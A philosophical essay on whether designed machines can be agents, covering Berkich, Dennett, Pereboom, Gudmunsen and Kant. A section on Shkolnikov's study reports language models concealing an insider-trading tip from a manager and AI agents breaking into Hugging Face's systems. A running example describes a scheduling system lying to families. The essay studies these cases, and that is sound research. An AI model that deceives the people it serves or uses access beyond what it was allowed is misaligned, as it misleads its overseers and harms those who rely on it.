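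Some people argue that we are not machines because a machine follows rules, and no set of rules could cover what a person should do in every situation. Turing agrees that there can't be such a set. For example, a driver whose rule is to stop at a red light and go at a green one might meet a light that shows both. But he thinks the argument confuses rules of conduct, which a person can be aware of and obey, with laws of nature, which govern a person's body whether or not the person knows about them. The laws of physics still govern the driver's brain when his rules of conduct don't cover the situation.

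The defender can reply more simply that people aren't artefacts. This is correct on the definition used here, and it saves the plain argument from Searle's objection. But people work by physical mechanism too, so mechanism can't be what makes the objective attitude the only fitting one. The defender would have to exclude machines because somebody made them, and that is the only relevant difference between Nadia and her copy on the morning the copy wakes up.

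## Does a machine's agency belong to whoever designed it?

Berkich presents an argument that having a designer can rule out agency. On the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi page that discusses Wolf's robot, he contrasts *original agency*, which is a thing's own, with *derived agency*, which a thing has only because someone else acts through it. A robot under remote control has only its operator's agency. Berkich asks whether a robot that runs by itself has only its designer's agency.

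### Ted's trap and Ted's robot

Ted is a paranoid survivalist who sits in his shack with a gun aimed at the door, ready to kill anyone who tries to come in. After twenty hours he nods off, then wakes, frightened that he was defenceless for a few seconds. So he rigs strings and pulleys to fire the gun into the doorway whenever the door opens, and goes to bed. Berkich says that if the trap kills the postman, it makes far more sense to put Ted in a secure psychiatric hospital than to put the trap there.

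In the second case, Ted is also a skilled roboticist. He builds a wheeled robot with three arms that end in automatic guns. Its cameras pick out faces and compare them with a stored list of friends, and it immediately shoots anyone who isn't on the list. The robot adds a face whenever Ted opens the door and talks to somebody in a normal voice, so the regular postman is safe. Then the postman falls ill, and the robot, which is working perfectly, shoots his substitute. Berkich thinks that this killing is as much Ted's doing as the trap's would have been. We would scrap the robot to prevent more deaths, not to punish it, and Ted would still go to hospital.

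Berkich's general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Necessarily, if something is an agent, it has original agency.
2. Necessarily, if somebody designed and programmed a thing, it has only derived agency.
3. Necessarily, if a thing has only derived agency, it does not have original agency.
4. Necessarily, somebody designed and programmed every machine.
5. So no machine can be an agent.

The argument is valid. Take any machine in any possible world. Somebody designed and programmed it, so it has only derived agency. It therefore lacks original agency, and so it isn't an agent. The third premise is true because of what "only" means, and the first is hard to deny if original agency is just agency of one's own. The dispute is over the second premise and the word "programmed" in the fourth.

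The word "derived" has a weaker and a stronger sense. A woman's height derives from her parents, but she is the one who is tall. The words on an answering machine derive from the caller in the stronger sense, because the caller is the one speaking. The argument that a machine's agency belongs to its designer depends on the stronger sense, in which the designer is the one who acts. It isn't enough that the machine got its abilities from a designer, since we all got our abilities from somewhere.

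The trap's agency seems to belong to Ted. He wants to shoot whoever opens the door, and the strings only carry this out. The robot is a harder case, and asking whom to lock up doesn't settle it, because that question is about responsible agency. Suppose Ted had trained a guard dog to attack strangers and it killed the substitute postman. The authorities would destroy the dog to prevent another death and then deal with Ted. But the dog is still a minimal agent, because it saw a stranger and wanted to bite him. Ted's own case is also less simple than Berkich suggests. If Ted is deranged enough to belong in a hospital instead of a prison, the authorities will detain him for much the same reason they scrap his robot, but nobody infers from this that he wasn't acting.

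### Machines that learn, evolve or surprise their makers

One objection Berkich considers is that some machines design other machines. He replies that the designed machine's agency is then derived in two or more steps. This is right if the first machine's agency was derived, since passing agency on does not make it original.

Another objection is that some machines follow instructions that nobody wrote. Engineers may train a machine by reward and punishment, or use a *genetic algorithm*, which copies programs with random changes and keeps the copies that do best. Berkich answers that the agency of these machines derives from whoever gave the rewards and punishments or directed the evolution.

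This answer may also imply that the agency of children and dogs belongs to someone else, because parents reward and punish their children, and people have bred dogs for thousands of years to herd, guard and fetch. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, counts dogs as a borderline case of design. A sheepdog is eager to round up sheep because breeders wanted dogs that would do it. But the dog itself wants to round them up, sometimes against its owner's wishes. Berkich could reply that wolves had wants before anyone bred them, whereas a machine starts with none. That is a real difference in where the wants came from, but it doesn't show that a sheepdog's wants are its own and a machine's would not be.

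Berkich also says that when a machine surprises its maker, the designer deserves the praise and the machine never does. He is right that surprise alone proves nothing, since dice surprise the people who make them. But the designer doesn't always deserve the credit either. If Putnam's robot invented a joke, its programmer could not claim to have invented it. And if Ted's robot had unexpectedly spared the substitute postman, Ted would deserve no praise for an act of mercy he had done his best to prevent.

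### Evolution as a designer

Berkich models his distinction on an older one about meaning. Philosophers use *intentionality* for the way thoughts, words and pictures are about things. A shopping list is about milk only because people use ink marks that way, so its intentionality is derived. Many philosophers hold that a thought about milk has original intentionality, which it doesn't get from anyone.

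The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects this contrast in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). He begins with a vending machine that accepts American quarters. When it accepts a worthless metal disc, it has made a mistake. If somebody moves the machine to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which have the same size, weight and metal, accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Its states count as right or wrong only in relation to what its owners use it for. Dennett's opponents accept this about the vending machine but deny that anything similar is true of people.

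Dennett then asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after you, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule. While you sleep, the robot has to find energy, notice danger and make its own plans. It may need to form alliances with robots protecting other sleepers, and one of those robots may persuade it to give up its mission. If a designed thing can have only derived intentionality, this robot never really plans anything. But according to the biologist Richard Dawkins, our bodies are "survival machines" that natural selection built to preserve our genes. "We are artifacts, in effect", Dennett concludes, so if the robot's purposes are derived, ours are too.

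Dennett thinks that nothing, including the robot, has original intentionality. His paper is about meaning, but the same reasoning raises a problem for Berkich's argument about agency. If evolution's design leaves us with only derived agency, then Berkich's first premise implies that no human being is an agent. If we have original agency even though evolution designed us, then design alone doesn't make agency derived, and Berkich has to say what difference a human designer makes.

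The obvious difference between a human designer and natural selection is that the designer has intentions. Gudmunsen points out that we can say a frog's long tongue is for catching flies, although nobody ever intended it for that. Evolution designs things only in this sense. Dennett stresses that natural selection has no foresight, and he finds it a little embarrassing to derive our purposes from genes, which aren't intelligent enough to have any. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* also questions whether his account is biologically plausible. Replying in *Postscript, 1994* to philosophers who simply dismissed the idea, Dennett (1994) said he was astonished, because nobody disputes the biology. But one can accept that natural selection shaped our bodies and still deny that genes act through us. Genes don't make plans, so a couple who use contraception aren't defying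 one.

This reply protects human agency, but it doesn't show that the robot lacks any. You had a plan when you built the robot. But suppose that after you have been asleep for three hundred years, another robot persuades yours to abandon your capsule in a desert. You can hardly be the one acting, because you would be horrified. If nobody but the robot could be abandoning you, then either the robot is acting or nobody is, and the fact that you designed it doesn't settle which.

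The philosopher Fred Dretske took a position in between, in correspondence that Dennett quotes. Dretske thought that engineers could build an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. The engineers assign functions to the robot's parts, but once it begins to learn from its surroundings, its inner states can acquire functions that nobody assigned. He accepted that on this view no creature has innate beliefs. So when a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, it can't be acting on beliefs or desires, even though this serves its interests, because it hasn't learned anything yet.

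Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when the meaning is fixed. This is a serious problem for a theory of what exactly a state means, but less serious for a theory of agency, since children become rational agents gradually, without any sharp line. If Dretske was right, Berkich's answer about rewards is wrong, because learning could give a machine purposes of its own.

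### A human being made to order

Two examples from the free will debate come closer to Berkich's second premise than Dennett's robot does, because they involve a human being whose designer has intentions.

The first story is by Alfred Mele, whom Gudmunsen quotes at length. In it, Diana knows everything about the state of her universe and its deterministic laws. She assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary, because she wants a certain event to happen thirty years later. The zygote grows into a man, Ernie, who has ideal self-control. At thirty he thinks carefully, judges that one course of action is best and takes it, and the event occurs as Diana planned. In a later version, she plans everything Ernie ever does.

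In Derk Pereboom's example, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. Buckareff (2025) sets out the example's four versions in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. In the first, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee that he will decide to kill her. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and have left him alone since. In the third, a strict upbringing had the same effect. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first version and that no step from one version to the next makes a relevant difference. He concludes that nobody whose actions are determined is responsible for them.

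Pereboom and Mele ask whether Plum and Ernie are free and responsible, and both assume that their characters are agents who deliberate and decide. Yet somebody designed Ernie, and neuroscientists designed and programmed the Plum in Pereboom's second case. If Berkich's second premise is true, this Plum has only the neuroscientists' agency and has never decided anything himself.

Berkich could complain that the examples beg the question by describing these men as deliberating, but his alternative is hard to believe. Ernie might have the same body and brain as a man conceived in the usual way. If Diana is the one who really acts when Ernie weighs his options, she is still acting thirty years after she finished her work, and perhaps long after she has forgotten him. It would also follow that any of us could learn from a hospital record that we had never made a decision.

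Buckareff argues that the first Plum isn't an agent when he "decides" to kill White. He compares the case to Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads your intentions and chooses to produce the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. You intend to raise your arm, and it goes up, but only because the neurophysiologist decided that it should. On Buckareff's account, you exercise agency only if you form an intention in response to reasons and then guide the process yourself until you have carried it out. The neuroscientists with the button take over that guidance. An implant that replaced a damaged part of Plum's brain would not, even though somebody designed it, because it would help him make up his own mind.

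If Buckareff is right, controlling an agent during an action can destroy its agency, even though designing it beforehand need not. He says little about the second Plum or about Ernie, but suggests that agents in such cases lack free agency, if anything, and not agency altogether. This fits the difference between Wolf's operated robot and a robot that runs by itself.

But a designer can take control without being present. Buckareff adds that if a surgeon implanted a device to intervene on his behalf, the device would undermine the victim's agency just as the surgeon would. Ted's trap is such a device, and it works for him while he sleeps. The question is whether his robot also merely carries out a decision Ted has already made, or guides its actions by reasons of its own. A face's failure to match a list is a poor candidate for such a reason, so Berkich may well be right about this robot.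 But if he is, it is because Ted's design is very simple, and another designer might build a robot that does act for its own reasons.

### Which origins matter?

Some philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt, think that how Plum came to be selfish doesn't affect whether he is responsible. According to Gudmunsen, Frankfurt held that if someone identifies with the motives he acts on, it makes no difference what caused them. This is an internalist view. Externalists think that history matters too, but they disagree about which histories are bad.

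| Is Plum responsible if... | Frankfurt | Fischer | Gudmunsen | Pereboom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neuroscientists press the button | Yes | No | No | No |
| neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Fischer thinks that a person's way of reasoning has to be his own. The button imposes a way of reasoning on a man who already had another, whereas the programming at the start of his life doesn't, because there was nobody yet to impose it on. Mele likewise distinguishes Ernie from Beth, a philosopher whose dean thinks she should work harder and hires scientists to replace her values overnight with those of a more industrious colleague. The scientists override values Beth already had, but Ernie never had any others. If the trouble is that someone has overridden a person's values, a newly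 built machine is in Ernie's position.

Gudmunsen holds that you aren't responsible for an action if its *causal source* is something another agent did. He takes the idea from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. Roughly, the causal source is whatever the action depends on most reliably. If you travel home because you decided to, and would have stayed away if you had decided to, your decision is the source. If a kidnapper would have taken you home whatever you decided, the kidnapper is the source. Diana is the source of what Ernie does, but ordinary parents are not the source of what their children do, because deciding to have a child settles almost nothing about how the child will behave.

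This is the best available defence of something like Berkich's second premise, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose that Beth's values were changed in exactly the same way by a freak electrical field she flew through, instead of by scientists. Mele thinks this would violate her autonomy as much as the scientists did. Gudmunsen accepts that on his view it would not. But she wakes up with the same strange values in either case, and had no more say in them. The scientists may owe her an apology, but that is no reason to think her new values are less her own than if the field had caused them.

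Gudmunsen thinks that designers are the causal source of most of what current machines do, because if circumstances had been different, the designers would have changed the machine to get the same result. For example, somebody who wanted a golf ball for use on the moon would make it heavier. This test works well for Ted's robot. If strangers had worn masks, Ted would have given the robot another way to recognise them, and the substitute postman would still have died. But the test works badly for results that nobody wanted. If the company behind Nadia's system never meant it to lie about the cancelled visit, the company wouldn't have redesigned the system to keep it lying. So by the same test, the company may be the source of the timetable but not of the lie.

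Even Gudmunsen doesn't believe design always removes the autonomy required for responsibility. He thinks artificial agents could have it if engineers let them evolve under forces that no engineer closely controlled. He also never doubts that artificial systems without this autonomy can be agents in a more modest sense, a possibility that Berkich's conclusion rules out.

### Artefacts, toy cars and Mars rovers

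Perhaps artefacts are second-rate in some deeper way, so that nothing about them is really their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definition of an artefact as an object made intentionally for some purpose. A thing that owes what it is to somebody's intentions can seem less real than a tree or a rat.

Baker came to reject this, although in 1981 she had argued, on other grounds, that computers can't act. In a passage that Berkich quotes, she says that an artefact's dependence on its maker's purposes isn't an "ontological deficiency", meaning that artefacts exist as fully as natural objects do. She also expects the distinction between artefacts and natural objects to become less clear. Her examples include programs that mutate and compete, batteries that run on living microbes, and rats that an experimenter can steer through electrodes in their brains. *The Metaphysics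 of Malfunction* makes a similar point about telephones, which need an intended function to be telephones but are no less part of the world.

This doesn't prove that any artefact is an agent. A telephone is real but never does anything on its own account. But the rat shows that being partly an artefact doesn't settle whether something acts for itself. When the experimenter sends the rat left, the turn is his doing, but when he switches off the electrodes and it runs to some cheese, it is acting for itself, even though the wires are still in its head.

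Berkich takes a more moderate view in his 2018 paper than the argument about Ted would suggest. He describes a clockwork toy car that came with plastic discs. Each disc had a different pattern of notches that steered the wheels, so choosing a disc "programmed" the car to follow a particular route. Berkich thinks that sceptics picture every machine like this, with a programmer who settles in advance what it will do. But a car could have a sensor and a disc that notched itself when the car met an obstacle. It could adjust the notches according to whether it was getting closer to a goal. It could also discard the discs that left it stuck and copy the ones that worked. He writes that programs that evolve in this way have, strictly speaking, no programmer. If he is right, the fourth premise of the argument about Ted is false unless "programmed" covers any kind of deliberate training or selection.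 In that case, the second premise has to cover training and selection too.

Berkich's real-world example is the pair of Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control set their destinations, but the rovers mapped the ground themselves, compared possible routes by slope and obstacles, and chose one. Berkich calls this forming an intention "of the crudest sort", and adds that somebody still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires. His conclusion is modest, but it is incompatible with the view that being designed always makes a machine's acts an extension of its designer's.

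A defender of that view could object that mission control supplied the rover's goal. But a taxi passenger also supplies the goal, and the driver who picks the route is still an agent. The driver, however, has his own reason to go there because he wants the fare, while the rover doesn't seem to want anything in return for crossing a crater. If every goal a machine has comes from somebody else, perhaps none of its actions are really its own.

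### How could anyone tell whose objective it is?

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, treats this worry as an experimental question. He defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective, and asks what would show that a language model has such an objective. He compares a model that misleads someone to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener is deceived, but the plan came from whoever wrote the script.

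Asking a system what it was trying to do doesn't help much, because it may make up its account when asked. Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread over all ten, because they had never made a choice. When he instead put a secret choice into their instructions, they gave about 99.9% of the probability to the right answer. Once a model had named an option, it would also explain why it had picked it.

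In Shkolnikov's main experiments, the models played an automated trader that had bought shares after an illegal tip. A manager then asked whether the trader had received inside information. He measured how strongly each model favoured the answer that hid the tip.

The preference for hiding the tip was stronger when the manager didn't already know about it, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen, though the effect almost disappeared in Qwen when the question was phrased negatively. So the chance to mislead somebody affected what the models favoured, and they weren't just producing false answers at random.

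He then told the trader that its objective was to maximise returns. If this objective had been driving the models, it should have made them hide the tip when hiding it protected the profits, and admit it when hiding it would lose money. Instead, it made both models somewhat more inclined to hide the tip in either case. Shkolnikov treats this result as tentative because the models didn't reliably keep track of the payoffs. But it suggests that giving a system an objective doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue it, which is a problem for the view that a machine's goals are simply whatever its user typed in.

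Finally, Shkolnikov compared models that had only a motive to hide the tip with models he had also told to hide it. The explicit instruction raised the preference for hiding it by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. With only the motive, the models didn't reliably arrive at the strategy. Even if one had, he says, it might have learned the strategy from its training data. He makes a similar point about the incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The task instructions had supplied the objective, and the surrounding software kept restarting the models until they finished. He takes the incident as strong evidence of what the models can do but no evidence of malice.

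Shkolnikov concludes more generally that training and inputs, with some randomness in the choice of words, explain everything a language model does, so its behaviour can never show that it has a further objective of its own. This standard is too strict. Genes, upbringing and present circumstances may explain everything Nadia does, but we don't conclude that her wish to see her father fed belongs to somebody else. Shkolnikov himself credits even bacteria and the Venus flytrap with biological objectives, even though natural selection supplied them.

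His argument wrongly treats two kinds of outside influence alike. Someone who lies only because he is reading from a script stops when the script is taken away, but someone whose parents brought him up to lie will go on lying after they are dead. Both men got their lies from other people, but only the second is a dishonest man. Instructions typed into a model are like the script, while training is more like the upbringing because it changes the system itself.

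Shkolnikov's own remarks suggest better tests. If a system stops pursuing an objective as soon as somebody changes its instructions or removes the software that keeps restarting it, the objective wasn't the system's. He warns that continuing to pursue an objective isn't enough, since a language model keeps producing text until something stops it. The objective would also have to shape what the system does in new situations.

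Suppose Nadia's company deletes the instruction about the budget, but the system keeps lying to other families about cancelled visits, finding new excuses when the old ones stop working. Engineers then find a state inside the system that represents deceiving the families, and they make the system honest by altering that state. The objective is then the system's own, even if it came from careless training. Whether Nadia could fittingly resent the system would still depend on whether it could understand what was wrong with lying to her.

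## Does Kant's account of rational agency exclude machines?

An objective can be a system's own even if the system has no view about whether to pursue it. A sheepdog's wish to round up sheep is its own, but the dog never asks whether it should. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that rational beings differ from everything else in nature because they can ask such questions. Several philosophers have used his account to argue that no machine could be a moral agent.

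### Acting on a law

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act "in accordance with the representation of laws". A dropped stone falls according to the law of gravity without having any idea of it, whereas a man who weighs his food each evening acts on a principle he has in mind, such as "if you want to lose weight, eat less". Kant calls the capacity to act on principles a *will* and identifies it with practical reason.

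The principles needn't be moral. Kant distinguishes *hypothetical imperatives*, which tell you what to do if you have a certain aim, from *categorical* ones, such as "Do not lie", which apply regardless of what you want. A doctor's instructions for curing a patient are hypothetical, and so are a poisoner's for killing him. Kant says the two are of equal worth to the extent that each achieves its aim perfectly. So a careful poisoner has a will in this sense, and so does the fraudster who checks his figures. But someone can do what a categorical imperative requires without acting on it. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because cheating would be bad for business.

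Acting on the representation of a law takes more than storing a rule. Nadia's system for scheduling her father's carers may contain a line of code about the budget that causes it to cancel visits, but the paper roll in a player piano also represents a tune and causes the piano to play it. A pianist who plays from a score can notice a wrong note or decide that a marking is a misprint. Likewise, the man with the kitchen scales can apply his principle to a restaurant meal, notice when he has broken the principle, and drop it if his doctor says he is too thin. Kant doesn't give this list, but abilities like these distinguish someone who follows a principle from something that merely behaves as if it did.

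### Acting under the idea of freedom

Kant argues next that a being with a will must regard itself as free. Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to move her father into a nursing home. She considers how often he falls, what he wants and what the home would cost, and concludes that he should move. If she then learned that a drug in her tea would have led her to this conclusion whatever the facts were, she would stop regarding it as her own judgement and think again. According to Kant, nobody can reason while knowingly taking direction from outside, because she would then have to attribute her judgement to an impulse rather than to her reason. A rational being must regard itself as "the author of its principles".

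This is a claim about how things look to someone who is deliberating, and it doesn't require her to think that physics leaves the outcome open. If a neuroscientist predicted Nadia's decision and sealed the prediction in an envelope, she might be certain that he was right. But if she opened the envelope and read "nursing home", she would still have to ask whether that was the right thing to do, and to answer she would have to think again about her father's falls and his wishes.

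Kant concludes that any being that can act only under the idea of freedom is really free "in a practical respect", meaning that it is bound by the same laws as a free being. He explains in a footnote that this approach lets him avoid having to prove theoretically that anyone is free.

He calls this freedom *autonomy*. A will is autonomous if it is a law to itself, and *heteronomous* if something else, such as an inclination, supplies its law. The law an autonomous will gives itself is the *categorical imperative*: act only on a principle that you could also will as a universal law. For example, a man who needs money and borrows it by falsely promising to repay it can't will that everyone in need do the same, because nobody would then believe such promises. For Kant, therefore, "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same".

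### The freedom of a turnspit

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant attacks a simpler account of freedom, on which an action is free if the causes that determine it lie inside the agent. Kant points out that we also call a projectile's motion free, because nothing pushes it in flight, and a clock's, because it moves its own hands. He calls this way of explaining human freedom a "wretched subterfuge". If a man's desires cause him to steal, and earlier events caused the desires, the causes of the theft are out of his power by the time he acts. A will free only in this sense would have the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up.

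Kant even considers a machine that thinks. If human beings were nothing more than a series of events in time, he says, we would be puppets or automata like those of Jacques de Vaucanson, a French inventor who built a mechanical duck and flute player. Self-consciousness would make us *thinking* automata, but we would be deluded if we took our sense of spontaneity for freedom.

Kant is writing about people here, though the passage can read like a verdict on machines. He adds that things subject to the "mechanism of nature" need not be "really material machines". The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had described a spiritual automaton, moved by ideas instead of matter, and Kant thinks it would have no more freedom than the turnspit. His objection therefore applies to anything whose actions result entirely from earlier events, whatever it is made of and whether or not it has a maker.

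### The argument in premises

These ideas can be turned into an argument about machines:

1. A rational agent acts on its own representation of laws.
2. Only a free being can act on its own representation of laws.
3. If earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything a thing does, it is not free.
4. Earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything a machine does.
5. So no machine is a rational agent.

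Dieter Schönecker sketches a similar argument in his chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and calls its conclusion obvious from a Kantian point of view. He adds that a quantum computer would be no exception, even if physics didn't fully determine what it did, because acting by chance is not giving oneself a law.

The argument is valid only if "free" means the same thing in all its premises. In the *Groundwork*, Kant supports the second premise by arguing that a rational being must act under the *idea* of freedom. The turnspit passage, which supports the third premise, is about *transcendental freedom*, meaning actual independence from every cause in time. If "free" means "acting under the idea of freedom", the third premise is false, because Nadia deliberates under that idea whether or not physics determines what she decides. If it means "transcendentally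 free", the third premise is true by definition, but the argument could then exclude human beings from agency too.

Kant accepts that human actions look just as determined when we observe them. He says that if we had enough insight into a man's character and circumstances, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse, "and nevertheless we may maintain that the man is free". He can say this because he distinguishes things as they appear to us, in space and time, from things as they are in themselves, which we can't know. Every event we can observe has a determining cause, but for all we know, the man as he is in himself is free.

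We know machines, like human beings, only as they appear to us. To exclude machines but not human beings, a defender of the argument would have to say that a machine is nothing more than what we observe, and Kant denies that anyone could know this.

A person has a reason to regard himself as free, because he is conscious of the moral law. He knows that he ought not to steal, and so takes himself to be able not to. But each of us has this evidence only in his own case. Kant attributes freedom to others because they are rational beings with a will, not because they are human. He says that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, and that experience of human nature could never prove that they are free. So if we met a new kind of thing that acted on principles, Kant's argument would commit us to treating it as free. Any argument from determinism against its freedom would apply equally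 to ours.

Kant's argument for freedom depends only on what reasoning involves. He does describe the will as a kind of causality that belongs to "living beings, insofar as they are rational", which someone could use to exclude machines by definition. But *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Manna and Nath, 2021) quotes a passage in which he extends the moral law to all finite beings with reason and will, and also to God. God doesn't have a metabolism, so biological life can't be what matters.

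The philosopher Yuk Hui has proposed replacing the Turing test with a "Kant test" of whether a machine can give itself moral laws. According to Roome (2026), in *Book Review*, Hui thinks that current systems sound fluent but would not pass, because moral action requires a freedom and a kind of judgement that cannot both be reduced to calculation. But if Kant is right, no experience can show that anything is free, so an examiner who relied only on observation could not pass humans either. At most, the examiner could find out whether a candidate applies principles to new cases and revises them for good reasons.

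### Kant's two standpoints and Strawson's two attitudes

Kant says that a rational being can consider itself from two standpoints, either as belonging to the world of the senses and subject to natural laws, or as belonging to what he calls the intelligible world and subject only to laws that have their basis in reason. Many readers have noticed that this resembles Strawson's contrast between the objective and participant attitudes. Allais argues in *Freedom and Forgiveness* that Kant can help explain what Strawson had in mind.

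As Allais reads them, neither philosopher tries to prove that people are responsible. Both begin with the fact that we see one another as responsible, and argue that determinism gives us no reason to stop. Both also think that scientific explanation leaves something out. Allais compares praising a clock for its reliability with respecting a person for her good will. We learn about the clock's inner workings from its reliability. If we learned from a friend's visit only which of her desires was strongest, we would have learned the same kind of thing about her. But from the participant's point of view, we see that she took our loneliness as a reason to come.

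Allais thinks the biggest difference between Kant and Strawson is that Kant takes responsibility to involve a second kind of causality, a power to begin a series of events that nothing earlier has settled. Strawson would probably have dismissed this as "panicky metaphysics".

Another difference, more important for machines, is that Strawson's attitudes are mainly ways of regarding other people, while Kant's standpoints are ways in which a rational being regards itself. Facts about a person can determine which of Strawson's attitudes is appropriate. When the neighbours learn about the deranged man's delusion, they have a reason to stop resenting him. But both of Kant's standpoints apply to everything a rational being does. A thief's act is an event with causes, and it is also something he ought not to have done, however much he learns about the causes.

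Strawson's distinction can therefore help us sort things we can fittingly resent from those we can't, if we know their capacities. Every rational being falls on both sides of Kant's distinction, so it can't be used this way. Kant's distinction also shows why a complete causal explanation of a machine would not be enough to justify the objective attitude, since Kant thought people could in principle be explained this way too.

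### Laws that somebody else wrote

A different Kantian objection concerns where a machine's principles come from. Manna and Nath argue that programmers write a machine's rules and choose them to bring its users pleasure or happiness. The rules are therefore hypothetical imperatives, and the machine's will, if it has one, is heteronomous.

This is a good objection to Ted's robot, which never considers whether it should shoot strangers. But Kant thinks the moral law is the same for everyone, so a rational being can give itself the law without inventing it. Most of us first heard "do not lie" from a parent. A child makes the rule her own when she sees for herself what is wrong with lying, whatever her parents' reasons for teaching it. If a machine could examine its rules in the same way and reject those that failed, it wouldn't matter much that a programmer had supplied them.

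Kant discusses a more powerful maker when he asks how people can be free if God created them. He answers that being created "cannot make the slightest difference" to their freedom, because God creates them as things in themselves and does not cause their actions in time. Unlike God, an engineer builds a robot at a particular time and is among the causes of what it later does. But Nadia's parents and teachers are also among the causes of what she does, and Kant doesn't think this makes her any less free.

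In 2009, Ryan Tonkens raised a further problem for *machine ethics*, the project of building machines that behave morally. White presents it as a dilemma in *Autonomous Reboot*. If engineers try to build a Kantian moral agent and fail, they will have a tool that always needs human direction. If they succeed, they will have acted wrongly by making a being with dignity merely as a means to their own ends. They would also owe it the rights and status of an equal, which Tonkens assumes they don't want to grant to a machine.

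White takes Tonkens to be arguing that an artificial Kantian agent is impossible. But the second half of the dilemma is a moral objection to building one, and an act can be wrong but still possible. For example, people can have a child merely to get a free farmhand, though it would be wrong. White also argues that we are morally required to create fully autonomous machines and to give the right kinds of machine human rights. This is a far stronger claim than that such machines are possible, and it needs more support.

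Tonkens also thinks that machine ethics has an un-Kantian goal, which is to build a machine that always acts ethically. He says such a machine would have no free will because its programmed rules would determine everything it did. His example is a military robot that could not hold its fire after receiving a sound order to shoot. But for Kant, a being that cannot do wrong can still be autonomous. Kant describes a *holy will*, such as God's, which always does what is right because it has no contrary inclinations, so the word "ought" doesn't apply to it. The military robot lacks autonomy because somebody else has to decide whether its orders are sound.

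### Must a moral agent feel respect?

Schönecker thinks the argument from freedom is sound but too easy, so he develops another. He allows that a computer might be able to run Kant's test, by taking a principle and checking whether a contradiction would arise if everyone acted on it. It would then act in accordance with duty. But he denies that it could ever act *from* duty, for the following reasons:

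1. Beings like us can grasp that the moral law binds us only through a feeling of respect for it.
2. Computers have no feelings.
3. So computers cannot grasp that the moral law binds them, and they do not have practical reason.

On this reading of Kant, we use reason to work out what we ought to do, and we become aware through respect that we really must do it. If Nadia's system worked out that lying to families fails the test and printed this result, it would still, in Schönecker's view, not understand what it is to be under an obligation.

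He supports the second premise with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Schönecker infers that a complete description of how something works leaves out what it feels, and that although we can know everything about how a computer works, there is nothing it is like to be one. But the example doesn't show that computers feel nothing. A complete physical description of Mary would also leave out what red is like for her, and she does experience it. If the example is convincing, it shows that we can't learn what a computer feels from its circuit diagram, which is a reason to be uncertain about whether it feels anything.

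Schönecker admits that one of two problems with his argument is that a holy will does what is right without needing to feel respect, so the feeling can't be essential to practical reason as such. He replies that a holy will still wills something, whereas a computer's states are not about anything, but he concedes that it is hard to explain how a will could act for the sake of the law without any such feeling.

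The other problem is that computers might come to have feelings. Schönecker says that if minds evolved out of unconscious matter, one could perhaps emerge from a computer, which is also a complicated arrangement of matter. He thinks this is very unlikely, because even a single living cell is extremely complex, and we have no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. This is a judgement about how simple computers are, and it could change if engineers built something more complex. He also holds that a computer with feelings still couldn't feel respect, because respect comes from reason and reason is not part of nature. But this argument rests on freedom again, and has the same difficulty excluding machines without excluding us.

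The philosopher Kendy Hess would reject the demand for feeling altogether, because she argues that corporations can be Kantian moral agents without being conscious. Suppose a drug company has a policy of publishing the results of every trial. Its committees apply the policy to new drugs, notice when a department has broken it, and keep to it when an embarrassing result costs the company millions. They may even have adopted it because they saw that nobody could trust published trials if every company hid its failures. The company seems to be acting on a principle it could will as a universal law, though nobody supposes that it has feelings beyond those of its staff.

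But a company, unlike a machine, has people in it who can feel respect for the law, just as the tobacco companies have people who can feel ashamed. So the example is better evidence that a principle can guide something that isn't itself conscious than that one can do so when nobody involved is conscious.

### Agency or autonomy?

Even if one of these arguments succeeded, it would not show that machines never act. In a passage from the *Critique of Pure Reason* that Manna and Nath quote, Kant says that sensory impulses affect human choice without making it necessary. Where impulses do make choice necessary, he speaks of an "animal power of choice". He denies that animals are moral agents but still credits them with choosing.

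The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who defends a version of Kant's ethics, makes this contrast central to her account of action. A dog that sees a sandwich on a low table wants it and takes it. A person who sees someone else's sandwich may feel the same impulse, but she can ask whether her hunger is a reason to take it. She may endorse the impulse and act on it as a reason, or reject it and perhaps stay hungry. On Korsgaard's view, the dog acts too, but its instincts play the role that principles play in a person's actions.

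Fyfe (2023), in *Constructing Our Moral World*, goes further and defends a theory, inspired by Korsgaard's, on which all living organisms are agents because of the special way their functions are directed at themselves. A theory like this might exclude machines that don't maintain themselves, whether or not they can reason.

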